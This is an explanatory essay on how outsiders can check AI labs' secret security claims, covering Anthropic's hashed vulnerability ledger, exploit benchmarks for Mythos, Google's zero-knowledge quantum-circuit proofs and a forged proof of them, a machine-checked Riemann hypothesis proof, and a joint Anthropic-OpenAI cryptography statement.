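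In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones after an August update. He therefore questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real. The withdrawals are weaker evidence against that claim than they seem, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone else already knew about the flaw or when an edit gives the entry a new hash. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and the date, so they can't check the reason.

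Garrity also found that Anthropic's summary gave 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high severity, compared with only 51.3% for the maintainers.

The security firms that Anthropic engaged gave severity ratings much closer to Claude's. By November, their ratings had matched Claude's exactly in 88% of 1,868 cases. Neither figure is conclusive, because the firms and the maintainers rated different sets of flaws, and maintainers often apply rules specific to their own project. Still, a claim of "thousands of high-severity flaws" depends heavily on who rates them.

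### What a hash does not prove

A matching hash proves that a document existed when the hash appeared. It does not prove that the document is true or that the flaw it describes is important. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their files "could be empty". Outsiders can check the document's truth and the flaw's importance only after Anthropic reveals the document.

Even if all 15 reports were true and important, they might not be typical, because Anthropic chose them from thousands. Carlini and colleagues did give some useful totals. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000. They pointed out that the lower figure makes sense only in hindsight.

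A seller can also cheat by committing to every possible outcome. To appear to have predicted ten yes-or-no events, a forecaster could write 1,024 documents, one for each combination of answers, and publish all the hashes in different places. After the events, they reveal only the correct document, which matches a hash published in advance.

To prevent this, a registry would have to list all of a seller's commitments, set a date for opening them, and count any unopened one as a failure. It would also have to check identities, because otherwise the forecaster could use 1,024 anonymous accounts. Sellers would have to open each commitment in full, because some schemes let a seller commit to many documents with one hash and reveal only one of them.

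This trick works less well for software flaws, since anyone can test a flaw once they have the details. But a developer could still commit to thousands of unchecked reports and reveal only the ones that turned out to be right. Anthropic's ledger limits this by keeping withdrawn entries, but it covers only findings the company has reported or plans to report. By November the company's models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, about five times the number of entries in the ledger.

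The outside firms had by then confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 candidates they had reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to the most severe findings, so the rate for the rest may differ.

### Testing the model instead of the evidence

In April, critics had little evidence to examine. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objected that the relevant pages of the model's system card gave no count of flaws and no false-alarm rate. VulnCheck searched the public database of software flaws and found 40 entries credited to Anthropic researchers. Only one mentioned Project Glasswing, the company's programme for using Mythos to protect important software. These low numbers are weak evidence against the model, because they would also be expected if most flaws were still secret, as Anthropic said.

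Schneier on Security raised a better objection: the size of the advance was unclear. The company Aisle had replicated many of the published examples with smaller models that anyone could use. But a flaw is easier to find when you already know there is one, so Aisle's result does not show that the smaller models could have made the original discoveries.

Outsiders can avoid much of this problem by testing a model on flaws that are no longer secret or on simulated attacks. Several did so:

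- The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model was a step up from earlier ones.
- In May the institute tested a newer version on two simulated networks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. No model had completed the second before.
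- ExploitBench, an academic benchmark, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that Mythos gained full control of that software in 21 cases. No other model managed it even once with the same tools.
- Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos was a major advance in turning flaws into working attacks.

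Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, but the benchmark's developers checked the results and transcripts. Memory is a greater worry, because a model may have seen old flaws in training. Carlini and colleagues noticed Mythos referring to published instructions in a few cases involving old flaws. But in at least one ExploitBench case, it used an approach that one of the benchmark's developers said nobody had published.

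These tests gave the public much better evidence of the model's ability than the hashes did. The hashes can show, more narrowly, that Anthropic did not make up its April examples afterwards.

### A proof that hides its evidence

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without saying which is which. Your friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You then say whether they swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced but still doesn't know either ball's colour.

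Computer scientists can do something similar for the output of a program. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof convinces a reader that the program ran correctly and that the total was 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google used this method in March 2026 for a claim about quantum computers. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced that breaking the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies would take about a twentieth of the physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) that earlier estimates suggested. They said a future machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could do it in a few minutes. The claim rested on two new circuits, which are lists of instructions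 for a quantum computer. Google kept the circuits secret because they might help attackers.

Google kept its circuits secret but published a program that tests a circuit on 9,024 randomly chosen inputs and stops if any answer is wrong. The program also counts the circuit's qubits and its Toffoli gates, which are especially resource-intensive operations. Google then published zero-knowledge proofs that each of its circuits had passed the test and stayed within stated limits.

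A circuit that was wrong on one in 1,000 inputs would pass a test of 9,024 inputs only about once in 8,000 tries. Passing does not prove that the circuit is right on every possible input, but Trail of Bits notes that this kind of attack can tolerate rare errors.

The proofs covered only one step of the attack, a step that a quantum computer would have to repeat many times. The estimate of a few minutes also depended on assumptions about machines that nobody had built. So the public learned that Google had an efficient circuit for the most important step, as long as the program that checked the circuit had no bugs.

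### A forged proof and an open copy

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in the program and published a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's circuits. Google's original software accepted the proof as valid. One bug left the Toffoli gates uncounted, and another let the circuit use operations that are impossible on a real quantum computer.

The forged circuit used about 6 million Toffoli gates, but the proof gave the count as zero. That figure would make any expert suspicious, but the company could have chosen a more believable one. Nobody could have spotted the deception by inspecting the circuit, because a zero-knowledge proof keeps the circuit hidden.

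Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits says they do not affect Google's scientific claims. Trail of Bits found them only because Google had published its program and clear instructions. It argues that zero-knowledge proofs move the need for trust from scientific experts to software, rather than removing it.

André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published his own designs and code in full. On 1 June, Google's Craig Gidney, who had found the improved method, congratulated him on matching the secret circuits. The table uses figures from Trail of Bits and from Ivezic (2026), *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*.

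| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Can outsiders inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 reported, 6.0 million used | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |

Schrottenloher's work leaves little reason to doubt that Google had its circuits in March, though it does not strictly prove it. The public can also learn more from this work than from Google's proofs, because anyone can now inspect a circuit that requires about the same resources.

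In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) says that his team had not expected the secret to last a year, because an earlier paper of theirs already contained the main technique. He adds that announcing a secret solution attracts more people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can make it easier to find. He concludes that "we should just publish openly."

An AI laboratory could in principle use the same method to prove that a secret model had reached a certain score on a public test. This would take a great deal of computing power for a large model, since the proof has to cover every step of the computation. The proof also would not show how many other models the laboratory had tried.

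### Results that anyone can check

Some results don't need these methods, because a developer can safely publish all the evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system that nobody had yet deployed. Experts had thought breaking its smallest version would take about 2⁶⁴ steps. The new attack needs about 2³⁸, roughly 67 million times fewer.

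Anthropic published working code that, according to the blog Cryptography Engineering, runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that the scheme's designers had provided as a challenge. Anyone can therefore run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

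Anthropic announced a second attack at the same time, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. It estimated the attack to be 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it would still take far too long to run. Mythos found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Cryptography Engineering expresses doubt that anyone can yet say how much of the speedup is real. The public therefore has more reason to trust the HAWK result than the AES one, even though the same company announced both.

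A mathematical proof can be as easy to check as working code. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof's 17 million lines were far too many for a person to read, but they were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

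People still have to check that the theorem in the file is the one everyone cares about. Cryptography Engineering warned in July that this often takes an expert. The check is easier for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians know well and can state in a few lines.

Lean proofs and zero-knowledge proofs both require trust in software, but a Lean proof hides nothing, so anyone who suspects a bug in one checking program can run the whole proof through another. Michael Rubinstein's own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines. The public now knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true without having to trust Anthropic.

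### How much did the AI contribute?

A correct result does not show who found it. The Lean proof would be just as valid if Alpöge had written every line himself. In the account that thezvi quotes, Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A proof checker cannot test that account, which is probably honest but comes from an employee of the company that sells Claude.

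Anthropic described the human help in more detail for the two attacks on cryptography. One researcher, who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, worked with Mythos on HAWK and gave occasional advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours to find and check, and cost around $100,000.

For the AES attack, Anthropic published the researcher's prompts and the model's reasoning during the main discovery. They show that the model initially reasoned that there was nothing to find, and that the researcher kept telling it to look for something new. The researcher sent only three substantive prompts in the three days before the discovery, and none contained a mathematical idea, but a less persistent researcher might have found nothing.

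Such records are much better evidence than a statement that the AI worked "mostly autonomously", but they don't show its success rate. Anthropic calls these two attacks its strongest so far and mentions several smaller ones, but does not say how many systems Mythos studied without success.

A laboratory could make its account more believable by publishing a hash of the complete log as soon as a run ends, and the log later. That would prevent it from editing the log after computing the hash, but not from leaving things out beforehand. The best evidence would come from outsiders who gave the model new problems and controlled how much help it received, as First Proof did in its second round. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by helping academics build CryptanalysisBench, which lets others test models on many ciphers.

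### A discovery with no published evidence

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before publishing the statement. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers were not affected.

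Outsiders can't test any of this directly, but they have reasons to believe it. The two companies are rivals, so each could have gained by exposing a false claim from the other. Both also moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, which is costly and would make little sense if they had found nothing. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch.

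Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The agency doesn't sell AI models, so it has less reason than the companies to exaggerate. But the US government had briefed the agency, and its confirmation is much weaker evidence if it relied on that briefing than if its own mathematicians checked the work.

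The companies could publish a hash of their findings, which would later let outsiders check what they knew on 5 December but would give nobody a reason to believe them now. A zero-knowledge proof would give people a reason to believe them now, but the companies would have to state publicly what it proved, and that could mean naming the algorithm. Google's experience suggests that naming it would send many people looking for the same weakness.

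The public can be fairly confident, based on the joint statement and the British confirmation, that AI companies have found real weaknesses in cryptography in use today. That is enough reason for a bank to start moving to the newer standards sooner. But the statement and the confirmation do not show how serious the weaknesses are, or how much of the work the models did without human help.
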